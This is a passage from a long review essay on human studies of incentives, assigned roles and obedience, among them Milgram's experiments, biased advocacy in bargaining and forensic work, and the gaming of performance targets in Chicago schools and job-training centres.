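A very small payment may be worse than none. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, described an experiment in which 160 students at the University of Haifa answered 50 questions like those in an IQ test. They all received 60 shekels for coming. Some heard nothing about further pay, while others could earn 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The 1998 version of the paper gives these averages:

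| Pay per correct answer | Average correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

Eight of the students offered the tiny payment got no answers right, which almost certainly means that they didn't try. Among students with at least 16 correct answers, the average was 33.1 without pay and 30.7 with the tiny payment, a difference that could be due to chance. Roughly three-fifths of the overall drop in the average score came from more students scoring below 16 when offered the tiny payment. Gneezy and Rustichini had also chosen questions that depended mostly on effort. So the experiment is mainly evidence about whether people work, and much weaker evidence about how well they reason when they do.

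The researchers also told 53 other students that they would earn a shekel for each question a test-taker answered correctly, and asked whether they would give the test-taker a tenth of it. Forty-six said yes, although paying that amount led to worse results than paying nothing.

The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In *What Motivates Effort?*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 9,800 online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. A tenth of a cent per 100 points raised effort by 24% compared with no piece rate, although the experts they surveyed had predicted a 12% fall. Effort may have risen because the online workers expected to work for money. Even those without a piece rate read that their score wouldn't affect their payment. Gneezy and Rustichini thought that mentioning money changed how students saw the task, and their unpaid group never heard about pay for answers.

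A 2004 paper by James Heyman and Ariely is also often cited for the idea that low pay can reduce effort. It now carries a warning, *Expression of Concern*, in which Bauer and Ariely (2021) reported uncertainty about the values of its statistical tests. A team that repeated the work also found problems in the original, but told the news site Retraction Watch that it had mostly replicated the findings.

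### Incentives on IQ and school tests

If pay can change people's scores on an IQ test, such tests partly measure how much people want to do well. In 2011 Angela Duckworth and colleagues published a combined analysis of earlier experiments that seemed to show that pay had a large effect. Penn Today's *What role does motivation play in IQ testing?* (2011) reported that motivation accounted for about four points among people with above-average scores and almost 15 among those with below-average scores. A person who scores 15 points above average scores higher than about 84% of people.

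This result no longer stands. According to RIOT IQ's *The Impact of Motivation on IQ*, almost a quarter of the data came from a study by Stephen Breuning. His study also reported stronger effects than almost all the others. The journal retracted it for fraud in January 2025, after the researcher who wrote the RIOT IQ account asked it to. According to Retraction Watch's *IQ study retracted in fallout from decades-old misconduct report* (2025), Duckworth and colleagues redid their analysis and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for publication bias. They then retracted their own paper.

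Experiments with school tests have found smaller effects. Reviewing this research, Enke and colleagues describe the results as mixed or slightly positive, with gains of about 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations where there were any. In a 2019 study, Gneezy and other colleagues offered money to pupils in the United States and Shanghai just before a mathematics test. The Americans' scores rose substantially, while scores in Shanghai didn't change. Nobody can learn much mathematics in the minutes before a test, so the Americans must have had ability they weren't fully using. The pupils in Shanghai may already have been trying as hard as they could.

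This makes it harder to compare two people's competence at an assigned goal. If one does badly, she may lack the skill or see no reason to use it. But the results are consistent with Armstrong's view that the intelligence is there either way.

### Motivation crowding

Rewards might also reduce the interest people already have in a task. Edward Deci tested this idea in 1971 with college students and a puzzle called Soma. In the first of three sessions, everyone played with the puzzle freely. In the second, some of the students earned money for solving it. In the third, nobody was paid, and the students who had earned money spent less time playing than the others.

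Deci's explanation was that people work out why they do things partly by observing themselves. A student who solves puzzles while earning money may conclude that she is doing it for the money, and lose interest when the money stops. Many later explanations of motivation crowding instead concern what workers infer about the employer. According to the economist David Huffman, a worker might take an offer of performance pay as a sign that the task isn't enjoyable or has little social value. The hidden costs of control that Falk and Kosfeld found may arise similarly, since people took a required minimum as a sign of distrust.

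Researchers have argued for decades about how common motivation crowding is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the existing experiments and concluded that rewards did little harm overall. The main exception was a reward people expected simply for doing the task, however well they did it. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan responded in 1999 by analyzing 128 experiments, and found that expected rewards such as money usually reduced people's later interest, while praise increased it. Among other things, they criticized Cameron and Pierce for including dull tasks, in which people had little interest to lose. The two sides agreed that some rewards can weaken some people's interest in some tasks, but disagreed about how much this should worry a teacher or employer.

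The delivery manager may enjoy working out where the five days go until the firm gives her a bonus for it, and then stop thinking about the problem once the bonus ends. That would show that an assigned goal can change a person's motives, but the change would only be in how much she enjoys one task. The goal-slot claim requires a much larger change.

Deci's experiment also measured how long people chose to play, not how well they solved puzzles. Gneezy and Rustichini observed that the early research paid very little attention to performance. They cite one partial exception, in which teenagers who expected a tour of a university's psychology department as a reward did worse on several tasks. Dessi and Rustichini (2011) found that strong monetary incentives did not crowd out intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the task itself, but could draw out "too much" effort when that interest was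 already very high.

### Quantity, quality and effort aimed elsewhere

In 2014 Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford combined four decades of studies on motivation and performance. Intrinsic motivation predicted the quality of people's work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. This may be because people think better about goals they care about, but people also tend to enjoy what they are good at, so skill could be producing the interest.

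Employers and experimenters also tend to pay for quantity, which is easier to count than quality. An earlier review by Douglas Jenkins and colleagues, which Camerer and Hogarth summarise, found 41 studies of how pay affects the quantity of work and only six of how it affects quality. Most of the 41 found that pay raised output, while the effects on quality were weak. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, quality falls whenever pay for quantity draws effort away from it, even if the worker reasons as well as ever.

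To tell whether a reward makes people reason worse or only directs their effort elsewhere, a researcher has to change what the reward is for. Barry Schwartz did this in 1982 with people trying to discover the rules that determined which sequences of lever presses succeeded. Among those who had practised beforehand, unpaid people found 80% of the rules, and people paid only for finding a rule found 83%. Those paid a little for every successful sequence found only 63%, even if they could also earn money for finding the rule. They had probably learned a sequence that worked and kept repeating it, which was a sensible way to earn the small payments. Newcomers to the task found about 95% of the rules, regardless of pay.

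Paying Schwartz's practised participants for each success made them worse at finding rules, because it gave them a reason to stop looking. Money in itself did not have this effect. Similarly, a manager with a bonus for fast deliveries could fail to fix the warehouse and instead hire more vans each month, because that reliably earns the bonus.

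## Experiments that assign a side or give an order

A bonus can steer people toward one part of a problem, as it did for Schwartz's participants. An assigned goal may also change what people believe about the problem. Lawyers, for example, argue for whoever hired them and could often have argued for the other side. If researchers assign the sides at random, any systematic difference in what the two sides come to believe must come from the assignment.

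### One case file, two roles

Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a payment. For every five minutes without an agreement, each side lost $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the driver would have to pay the amount a real judge had set. That amount was $30,560, but neither person knew it. Every $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar. Before bargaining, each person guessed the judge's award and could earn a dollar by coming within $5,000 of it.

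Some pairs learned their roles before they read the file, while others learned them just before they bargained, after reading the file and making their guesses. Both groups had the same reason to want a good deal when they bargained, but 28% of the pairs who had known their roles while reading failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, calculate that knowing the roles first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by about $25,000. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, says the likely reason is that it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

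Giving Wentworth's route planner a new destination doesn't change the lengths of the roads on its map. These negotiators had the same file, but their assigned roles changed how strong its evidence looked to them. So even if people have a general planner, it isn't neutral, because the assigned goal affects the beliefs it works from.

The effect may be smaller than it first appeared. When Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019, the gap in guesses about the judge was 0.39 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original.

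People can also correct for the bias, at least in a laboratory. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same lawsuit with 49 pairs of business students, and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. The average gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 in these pairs and $21,783 in the rest. 4% of the pairs who listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not helped, because they expected their opponent to have it but thought they were immune.

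Later studies found that listing weaknesses helped less. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) randomly assigned each of 468 law students a client. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of what a judge would decide, but not in their views of a fair settlement. They also cite a study of practising lawyers with real cases, in which listing weaknesses did not reduce overconfidence.

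A lawyer with this bias may serve the client badly. A study cited by Stark and Milyavsky found that in about 2,000 California civil cases that went to trial, 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had turned down an offer that was better than what they got in court. These figures probably overstate how often lawyers misjudge, because cases in which both sides judged well are more likely to settle before trial. But Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) also linked bias to worse outcomes in a bargaining experiment, reported in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*. People negotiated under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money, and strikes lasted longer when the two sides had more biased ideas of what was fair.

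### Debaters and forensic experts

Competitive debaters are more practised at taking sides than most people. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters at four tournaments where the organisers announced a new motion each round and assigned sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, and just before speaking, debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's introduction of free movement, for example, the statement was that over 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area.

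On average, debaters who had to defend a motion thought factual claims in its favour were 7 percentage points more likely to be true than its opponents did. They also put the defending side's chance of winning most of the debates in other rooms 6 points higher than opponents did, though their own speaking skill could not affect those debates. Both gaps were about a quarter of a standard deviation and remained after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments. In two of the tournaments, accurate answers earned €5 on some questions and €50 on others, and the larger prize made no clear difference.

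More experienced debaters shifted their factual beliefs about half as much as less experienced ones, but their confidence shifted just as much. Even people who know that a coin toss could have put them on the other side seem to find their own side's case more convincing.

Forensic psychologists, unlike debaters, are supposed to be impartial when they advise courts on matters such as how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In real trials, lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them, so a disagreement between the two sides' experts doesn't show that being hired changed anyone's judgement. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, avoided this problem by having 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists review the same offenders' files, after deceiving some into thinking they were working for the prosecution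 and others for the defence.

The experts scored each offender on a psychopathy checklist that runs from 0 to 40. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, those who thought they worked for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher. When each of them is paired with an expert from the other side, the two scores differ by more than six points in nearly a third of the pairs. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, according to the abstract quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013). The bias was weaker on a more structured test that leaves less to the experts' judgement. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores to compare with the others', but the experts still didn't see themselves as biased.

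### Adopting the side, or persuading oneself

These results could mean that people partly adopt the goal of the side they are given and come to care whether it wins. Or they could mean that people keep their own goal of doing well, and persuade themselves of their case because people argue better for what they believe.

There is some evidence that people adopt assigned goals as their own. The legal scholar Dan Simon and colleagues asked people to investigate a case of alleged cheating for either the university or the student, and told them to be fair and objective. The participants still began to want their side to win. In a later study, those who wanted this more strongly also showed more bias.

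The debaters showed much less sign of adopting their side's cause. They divided up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and a charity connected with the motion. Before the debate, the side they had drawn moved their choice by only a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which could easily be chance. Their own politics moved it by about four times as much. After the debate, the effect of the side was larger but still only a fifth of a step. If they had adopted the goal, we would expect their donations to change at least as much as their beliefs about survey results. The comparison is imperfect because the charity question came last and debaters at the online tournaments may have rushed it.

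Self-persuasion has better support. *Persuasion and Self-Persuasion* (Imperfect Cognitions, 2020) describes an experiment in which people became more confident about how they had done on an intellectual test after learning that they could earn money by convincing others of their ability. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive. Nobody had assigned these people a side, so they weren't adopting someone else's cause. Judges also gave slightly higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match the side they drew, though this result is only suggestive.

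But a wish to win doesn't fully explain the bias, which can persist after the contest ends. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, asked 149 students to act as interns for either the prosecution or the defence in a theft case. The students spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for their side. Their role then ended, and they predicted whether a real court had convicted the defendant. They were paid €5 for a correct answer, so they no longer had any reason to favour their old side. Of the prosecution interns, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of the defence interns. In a second experiment the prize was €100, paid to one participant in ten, and the figures were 56% and 40%. Neither difference is conclusive, but the two are almost the same size.

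The prosecution interns gave much less weight to evidence of innocence than they had given similar information in an unrelated story, while the defence interns gave less weight to evidence of guilt. Engel and Glöckner's explanation is that people make sense of a case by building a coherent story and discounting whatever doesn't fit. If so, much of the bias is a by-product of preparing one side, and people would have it even if they cared about neither the client nor the prize.

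The instrumental explanation therefore fits the negotiators and debaters best. They wanted money, grades or a good tournament result before they knew which side they would argue, and the assignment only changed what they had to do to get it. The forensic experts are harder to classify, because nobody had asked them to win anything. *Adversarial allegiance* (2015) reports that the psychologist Stanley Brodsky attributes their bias to loyalty to an in-group, which would be a mild form of identification. But an expert who hopes to be hired again also has reason to please the lawyers, and the experiment can't separate these motives.

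### Milgram's experiments

Arguing for a randomly chosen side rarely goes against anyone's conscience, but in the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram assigned people a goal that did. He recruited men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what he called a study of memory, and paid them $4.50, which they could keep whatever happened after they arrived. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher" and Milgram's accomplice the "learner". The teacher was told to give the learner an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The shocks were fake, but the teacher was not supposed to know that.

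In the first version, published in 1963, the learner sat in another room. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon afterwards stopped answering. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods in order: he asked the teacher to continue, said the experiment required it, said it was absolutely essential, and finally said, "You have no other choice, you must go on." Of the 40 men, 26 (65%) went all the way to 450 volts.

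Milgram tried more than 20 variations. His 1974 book, *Obedience to Authority*, gives these results among others:

| Variation | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The learner is in another room and pounds on the wall | 65% |
| The learner is in the same room | 40% |
| The teacher has to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30% |
| The experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 21% |
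| Someone who seems to be another volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 10% |
| Teachers choose the voltage themselves | 3% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |

When teachers could choose the voltage, nearly all of them kept it low, so it seems unlikely that they wanted to hurt anyone. Pay can't explain why teachers obeyed orders to continue, because the money was already theirs. But a person may obey to avoid an embarrassing argument, which is also an instrumental reason.

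The telephone variation is the closest to having nobody check the delivery manager's work. Some teachers assured the experimenter that they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. They used their initiative to get around the assigned goal without a confrontation, and they would have had no reason to do this if that goal had become their outermost one. Their behavior fits a wish to meet the experimenter's expectations, or at least to seem to.

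### The agentic state

Milgram's explanation of his results comes closer than any other psychological theory to describing a goal that can be swapped for another. He thought that people who enter an authority's system stop acting on their own purposes and start carrying out someone else's, a condition he called the "agentic state." In this state they still have a conscience, but they use it to judge how well they are doing their duty, and they hold the authority responsible for what the duty is. He suggested that people evolved this capacity because hierarchical groups work better when their members can give up control.

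Emilie Caspar and colleagues later found some support for part of this theory. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), volunteers pressed keys that could give another volunteer a real shock or take money from her, and each press produced a tone. People usually judge the time between an action and its result to be shorter when they chose the action freely. The volunteers judged the time between the press and the tone to be longer when an experimenter told them which key to press than when they chose for themselves. So an order may make people feel less like the cause of what they do. But this change in their sense of responsibility doesn't show that they have acquired a new goal.

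Milgram's participants also behaved as though they still had their old goals. Many of them, including many who went to 450 volts, sweated, trembled, argued with the experimenter or asked him to check on the learner. A person who wanted only to finish the experiment would have had no reason to be upset. Milgram explained the strain as a sign that the shift into the agentic state was incomplete. That may be true, but he had no way to measure the agentic state separately from obedience, so someone who stopped at 150 volts can be described as having left the state and someone who continued as being in it, whatever their real reasons were.

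The theory can explain why nobody continued when two experimenters disagreed, since there was no clear authority to obey. It explains less well why it mattered so much which room the learner was in, because the same man gave the same orders in both cases.

### Engaged followership

The psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher think participants continued because they believed in what the experimenter was trying to do. In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), written with Joanne Smith, they argue that participants felt pulled toward both the experimenter and the learner. Those who identified with the experimenter and the scientific work continued, and those who identified more with the learner stopped. They call this account engaged followership. It explains why participants obeyed less when the learner was in the same room, where he was harder to ignore.

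To test the idea, they asked people to read descriptions of Milgram's variations and rate how far each would make a participant identify with either man. Obedience had been higher in the variations that readers thought would encourage identification with the experimenter. But the readers were guessing how someone else would have felt. A reader who thinks that orders given by telephone weaken the bond with the experimenter may just be recognising that it is easier to disobey someone who isn't there.

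The best evidence for engaged followership comes from the prods. Jerry Burger partially repeated Milgram's experiment in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). For ethical reasons, he stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's comparable experiments, 79% of the people who went past that point continued to the end. Burger also screened out people who might find the experiment too stressful, and told participants three times that they could leave and keep their $50. In the basic version, 28 of 40 people (70%) were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version, a difference that could be due to chance. The result suggests people had not become much less obedient in 45 years, though Burger could not show how many would have reached 450 volts.

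When Burger and colleagues later examined what happened after each prod, they found that nobody continued after hearing the fourth, the only one that is plainly an order. This seems to conflict with the idea of an agentic state, because someone who has given up control to an authority should respond to a direct command at least as well as to a polite request. But the prods always came in the same sequence, so only the most reluctant people heard the fourth.

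Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney dealt with this problem in *Nothing by Mere Authority* (2014) by giving each participant only one of the prods. They could not ethically use shocks, so they asked participants to choose negative words to describe groups of people, starting with unpleasant groups and moving on to increasingly pleasant ones. The bare order again worked worst, and the statement that the experiment required participants to continue worked best. The comparison between prods is fair, although this task is very different from giving a stranger electric shocks.

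This result weakens the compliance explanation less than it weakens the agentic state explanation. Under the compliance explanation, people obey those who have a right to direct them, and an experimenter has no right to tell volunteers that they have no choice. The claim is also false, and hearing it may remind volunteers that they can leave. "The experiment requires that you continue" may work because the listener cares about science, or because it is something a scientist is entitled to say. A curt instruction also did worse in Latham and Erez's goal-setting experiments.

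### What participants believed

Critics have found further reasons to doubt the usual account in Milgram's papers at Yale. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the recordings and found that the experimenter often departed from his script and kept arguing with people who wanted to stop. She also questioned whether participants thought the shocks were real. In a questionnaire that Milgram sent out afterwards, 56% of respondents said they had fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had doubts but thought he probably was. In *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished breakdown of these answers, prepared by Milgram's assistant, and found that people who had fully believed in the shocks were more likely to have disobeyed.

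If many of the obedient participants thought nobody was in pain, the 65% figure is much weaker evidence of how far an order can override a person's values. But participants answered the questionnaire after learning that the shocks were fake. Those who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to remember having suspected this, unlike those who had stopped. Many participants' distress is also hard to explain if they thought nobody was being hurt.

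A more direct reply is a 1972 experiment in which Charles Sheridan and Richard King used a real victim, a puppy, which nobody could have supposed was acting. They told 26 students to give it increasingly strong shocks. The students could see and hear it react, and 20 of them went on to the highest level. The shocks were milder than the labels on the switches, and people may find it easier to hurt an animal than a person.

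The archive's evidence for engaged followership is also mixed. In *Happy to Have Been of Service* (2015), Haslam, Reicher and two colleagues show that many participants later wrote to say they were glad to have helped science, but by then Milgram had told them how valuable the research was. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz, in *Normalizing Trust* (2017), examined 91 interviews recorded within minutes of the sessions, before that message could have influenced anyone. Most obedient participants said that the learner wasn't really being harmed, and many said that they were following instructions. They did not usually say that they identified with science.

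These explanations may be excuses, but they also suggest that many participants trusted the experimenter when he said the shocks would cause no permanent damage. They may have seen the order as very unpleasant but still within what they had agreed to when they volunteered. Both this and the sharp drop in obedience when the experimenter left the room fit the compliance explanation better than the others. Identification with science probably influenced whose expectations mattered to participants, and a wish to avoid a scene may have kept some of them from leaving. The replacement explanation fits the evidence worst, because small changes in who was present, and where, made most people stop.

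## Gaming and cheating under assigned targets

Some of Milgram's participants told the experimenter they were raising the voltage while they pressed the lowest switch. Employees judged by a number can do something similar, because they can often raise the number without advancing the goal it stands for. Economists call this gaming, and the delivery manager would be doing it if she held parcels back to improve her average. Records of gaming are useful here because they show both that people were planning, sometimes cleverly, and what the plan was for.

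### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

From 1996, Chicago's public school system attached consequences to a multiple-choice test. A school went on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading, and if it didn't improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in some grades also needed a minimum score to move up. The city wanted children to learn more and used their scores to measure learning. In some classrooms, a teacher or administrator raised the scores by changing pupils' answers.

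Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two traces of this in the city's records from 1993 to 2000. One is a large gain that disappears the next year, since changing a pupil's answers teaches the pupil nothing. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes on a scale from 0 to 1, and did the same for those pupils' gain a year later. If the two ranks are *r₁* and *r₂*, the measure is

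*r₁² + (1 − r₂)²*

A class whose gain beats 95% of others one year and only 10% the next scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.1)², or about 1.71. If a gifted teacher produced the same first gain and the pupils' next gain beat 60% of others, the score would be about 1.06.

Cheating also leaves traces in the answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of questions for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt searched for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to arise by chance. They also looked for classes whose answers agreed unusually closely, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

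An honest class can show suspicious answers or a vanishing gain by luck, but the two were only weakly related among ordinary classes. Jacob and Levitt used those classes to estimate how often both should occur together without cheating, then counted the excess cases among the classes with the most suspicious answers. They concluded that serious cheating took place in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year. The true figure is probably higher, because their method caught fewer than 60% of cases when they tested it by changing six answers for half the pupils in a class.

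In 2002 the city let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision. The classes they most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous spring, about twice the city's average. On the retest a few weeks later, that gain fell to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns kept their gains, which went from 20.6 to 21.1 points.

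Cheating increased after 1996 in low-achieving classes, whose schools were most likely to face probation, but did not increase significantly in high-achieving ones. It was less common in classes where more pupils' scores were excluded from the official results. In classes where teachers cheated, they were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores were excluded.

Teachers cheated most for pupils who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally. A few extra correct answers could lift these pupils over the national norm, which would help keep the school off probation. Some teachers may have cheated out of kindness, to save a child from repeating a year, but that motive would have favored the weakest pupils, who were most at risk of being held back.

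### Closing cases at the right moment

Under an American law passed in 1982, more than 620 local centres trained people who were poor or had serious difficulty finding work. Congress wanted the trainees to gain skills that would raise their earnings for years. Measuring the effect on earnings properly is slow and expensive, because it requires estimating what trainees would have earned without the training. One evaluation of 16 centres took seven years and cost over $21 million.

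The Department of Labor therefore used a cheaper measure, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre officially closed their case. A centre that beat its target for the year received a modest budget increase. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) followed the measure through several revisions.

Under an earlier programme, centres could choose when to close a case, and some kept cases open for two or three years after last contact. The new rules required centres to close a case within 90 days of the last training or other service. Centres then used the 90 days to raise their reported employment rates. On average, if a person had a job when training ended, they closed the case immediately. They closed other cases as soon as the person found work, and kept the rest open until the last permitted day. If centres had had to report on the day training ended,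 their employment rates would have been 20% lower on average.

Waiting could be innocent, since finding a job takes time. The centres' behaviour at the end of the year is harder to excuse. Suppose a centre has a target of 64% and still has five unemployed people on its books who have finished training.

| Employed, out of 100 cases closed so far | Rate if it closes the five now | Best time to close them |
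|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66.7% | Now, because it still beats the target |
| 65 | 61.9% | Next year, because closing them now loses the award |
| 50 | 47.6% | Now, because it has already lost the award |

Courty and Marschke found that centres doing very well or very badly closed such cases sooner than centres near the target, although trainees' need for help did not depend on how close their centre was to an award.

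The centres that did this most also produced the smallest gains in trainees' earnings. Courty and Marschke concluded in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that gaming harmed the organisation's true goal. They attribute the harm to staff spending time on managing the figures that could have gone to training. Poorly run centres might also both train people badly and game more, in which case gaming would be partly a symptom of poor management.

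In 1990 the department began checking on trainees three months after their cases closed. In Courty and Marschke's survey, nine of the eleven managers who answered this part said their staff had started to monitor trainees until the three months were up. Some centres offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and staff urged employers to keep trainees on until the third month. Trainees probably welcomed all of this, but every manager said that after the third month the centre stopped offering job placement and counselling and did not contact them again.

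Later work on similar programmes found much the same. A review by Barnow and Smith (2004), *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, concluded that performance systems had mostly failed to increase the benefit of training but had encouraged "cream skimming", or choosing the clients who will be easiest to place. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied a public employment service whose contractors moved from partial to full payment by results. The contractors engaged in cream skimming and other gaming. More of the readily employable clients found jobs under the new contracts, but their jobs didn't last any longer.

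If gaming is common, a measure should become less informative once rewards depend on it. Courty and Marschke used this idea in *A General Test of Gaming* to detect gaming that nobody can observe directly. They compared how closely a measure tracked an organisation's true goal before and after the measure began to affect rewards, and found evidence that it tracked the goal less closely afterwards.

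### Sales at the end of the year

Businesses have the same problem with sales targets. A firm wants profitable sales all year, but it often measures its salespeople and executives by revenue within a fiscal year and pays them a bonus for passing a threshold. Manufacturers' sales tend to be higher at the end of their fiscal year, and lower at the beginning, than in the middle. This pattern remains after adjusting for seasonal changes in sales. Prices also vary over the fiscal year, which is consistent with salespeople offering discounts to close deals before the deadline.

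Some of the extra sales may come from people working harder as the deadline approaches. At one maker of contact lenses, sales rose towards the end of each quarter, and the salespeople appeared to have been shirking at the start. But a salesperson who gives a customer a discount to order in December instead of January spends the firm's money to move a sale by a few weeks, which makes sense only if she cares which year the sale counts towards.

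### Planning for the measure

These examples support the planning claim. To decide when to close a case, training centre staff had to forecast the year's results, track who had found work, and compare this year's award with next year's. Nobody had told them how to do this, and they found new methods when the rules changed. The Department of Labor seems to have learned about the method only from its results. Filling in a block of answers takes much less thought, but even some of the teachers who cheated chose their pupils carefully.

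If the assigned goal had become these people's outermost goal, most of this effort would have been pointless. A teacher who above all wanted her pupils to read better would gain nothing from an altered answer sheet, and the false score might hide a child's need for help. Someone who wanted trainees to have lasting careers would not lose interest in them after exactly three months.

People who care about a goal may still game a measure to protect that goal. The training centres' awards went into their budgets, so a manager might have timed her reports to train more people the following year. A teacher might alter answers because she thinks closing the school would hurt the children. Earnings gains were smaller at the centres that gamed most, which is evidence against this generous interpretation as a general account, though it may be true of some managers. Even then, the manager is using her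 own judgement about what the goal requires and overriding her principal's instructions about how to report results.

Not everyone games assigned targets. By Jacob and Levitt's estimate, the great majority of Chicago classrooms had no serious cheating in any given year, despite similar pressure. Some of those teachers may have cheated in ways the method missed, or feared getting caught. Others presumably thought cheating was wrong, as did some of the fundraisers who kept recording honest pledges when their firm checked less.

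### Overstated scores

Fear of getting caught matters much less in an experiment where cheating seems completely anonymous. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 students one minute to make words from seven letters in each of seven rounds. Some students were told to do their best, and others had a goal of nine words per round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot study. Some of the students with a goal earned $2 each time they met it, and everyone else received a flat $10.

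Afterwards, the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. The experimenters left the room, and students put their workbooks and answer sheets in separate sealed boxes. Those on the $2 scheme paid themselves from an envelope of cash. The students didn't know that each person had different letters in a final round. The researchers used these letters to match each workbook to its answer sheet without learning whose it was.

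| Instructions | Overstated at least one round | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds |
| Goal of nine, no pay for reaching it | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds |
| Goal of nine, $2 each time | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds |

Students with a goal overstated their word counts more often, mainly when they had narrowly missed. They averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds where they admitted missing. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that a near miss is more painful to admit.

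Honest mistakes are also most likely in a near miss, because a student who has written nine words may not notice that one is invalid. The researchers checked this by comparing overstatements with understatements, since carelessness should produce both. The two were about equally common in the do-your-best group, while overstatements were more common among students with a goal. This is good evidence that wanting to reach nine affected the reports. But these students' workbooks had nine numbered boxes on each page, so filling the last box may have made them feel they had succeeded, and some may have given themselves the benefit of the doubt without deciding to lie.

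The students on the $2 scheme seem to have wanted both the money and a story in which they had earned it. Someone who cared only about the money would have ticked every box, since the students could have taken all $14 without anyone knowing who they were. Yet most of them never overstated their results, and only one took any money for a round that she or he admitted missing, a single dollar.

### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

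*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) made the 2004 experiment part of a much broader attack on goal setting. It argued that researchers had overstated the benefits of specific, difficult goals and largely ignored their harms. It divided cheating into using dishonest means to reach a target and falsely claiming to have reached it.

Their examples came mostly from business. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears set its car-repair staff a quota of $147 in sales per hour, and staff across the company overcharged customers and sold them unnecessary repairs. Employees of the disk-drive maker MiniScribe shipped customers bricks instead of drives to meet shipping targets. At Bausch and Lomb, employees reported sales that never happened.

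Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose theory was the main one being criticized, replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). They objected that the evidence was largely anecdotes and selected "war stories". They responded to the finding that goals can cause cheating by writing, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?"

The critics' rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), conceded that experiments in which participants can cheat are not typical, but argued that the typical ones can't show how often people would cheat if they had the chance. It defended anecdotes as a source of research questions, while agreeing that they don't prove causation.

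Locke and Latham were right that the business cases are weak evidence. So many firms set ambitious targets that anyone looking for disasters among them will find some. The cases don't show how many firms set similar goals without a scandal, or how many had scandals without such goals. But the experiments are limited too, as the critics argued. In Latham's study of logging crews, for instance, the mill weighed every truck, so a driver couldn't report a full load that he didn't have. A large body of such studies can establish that goals raise performance when someone reliable measures it, yet provide almost no evidence about what people do when they report their own results.

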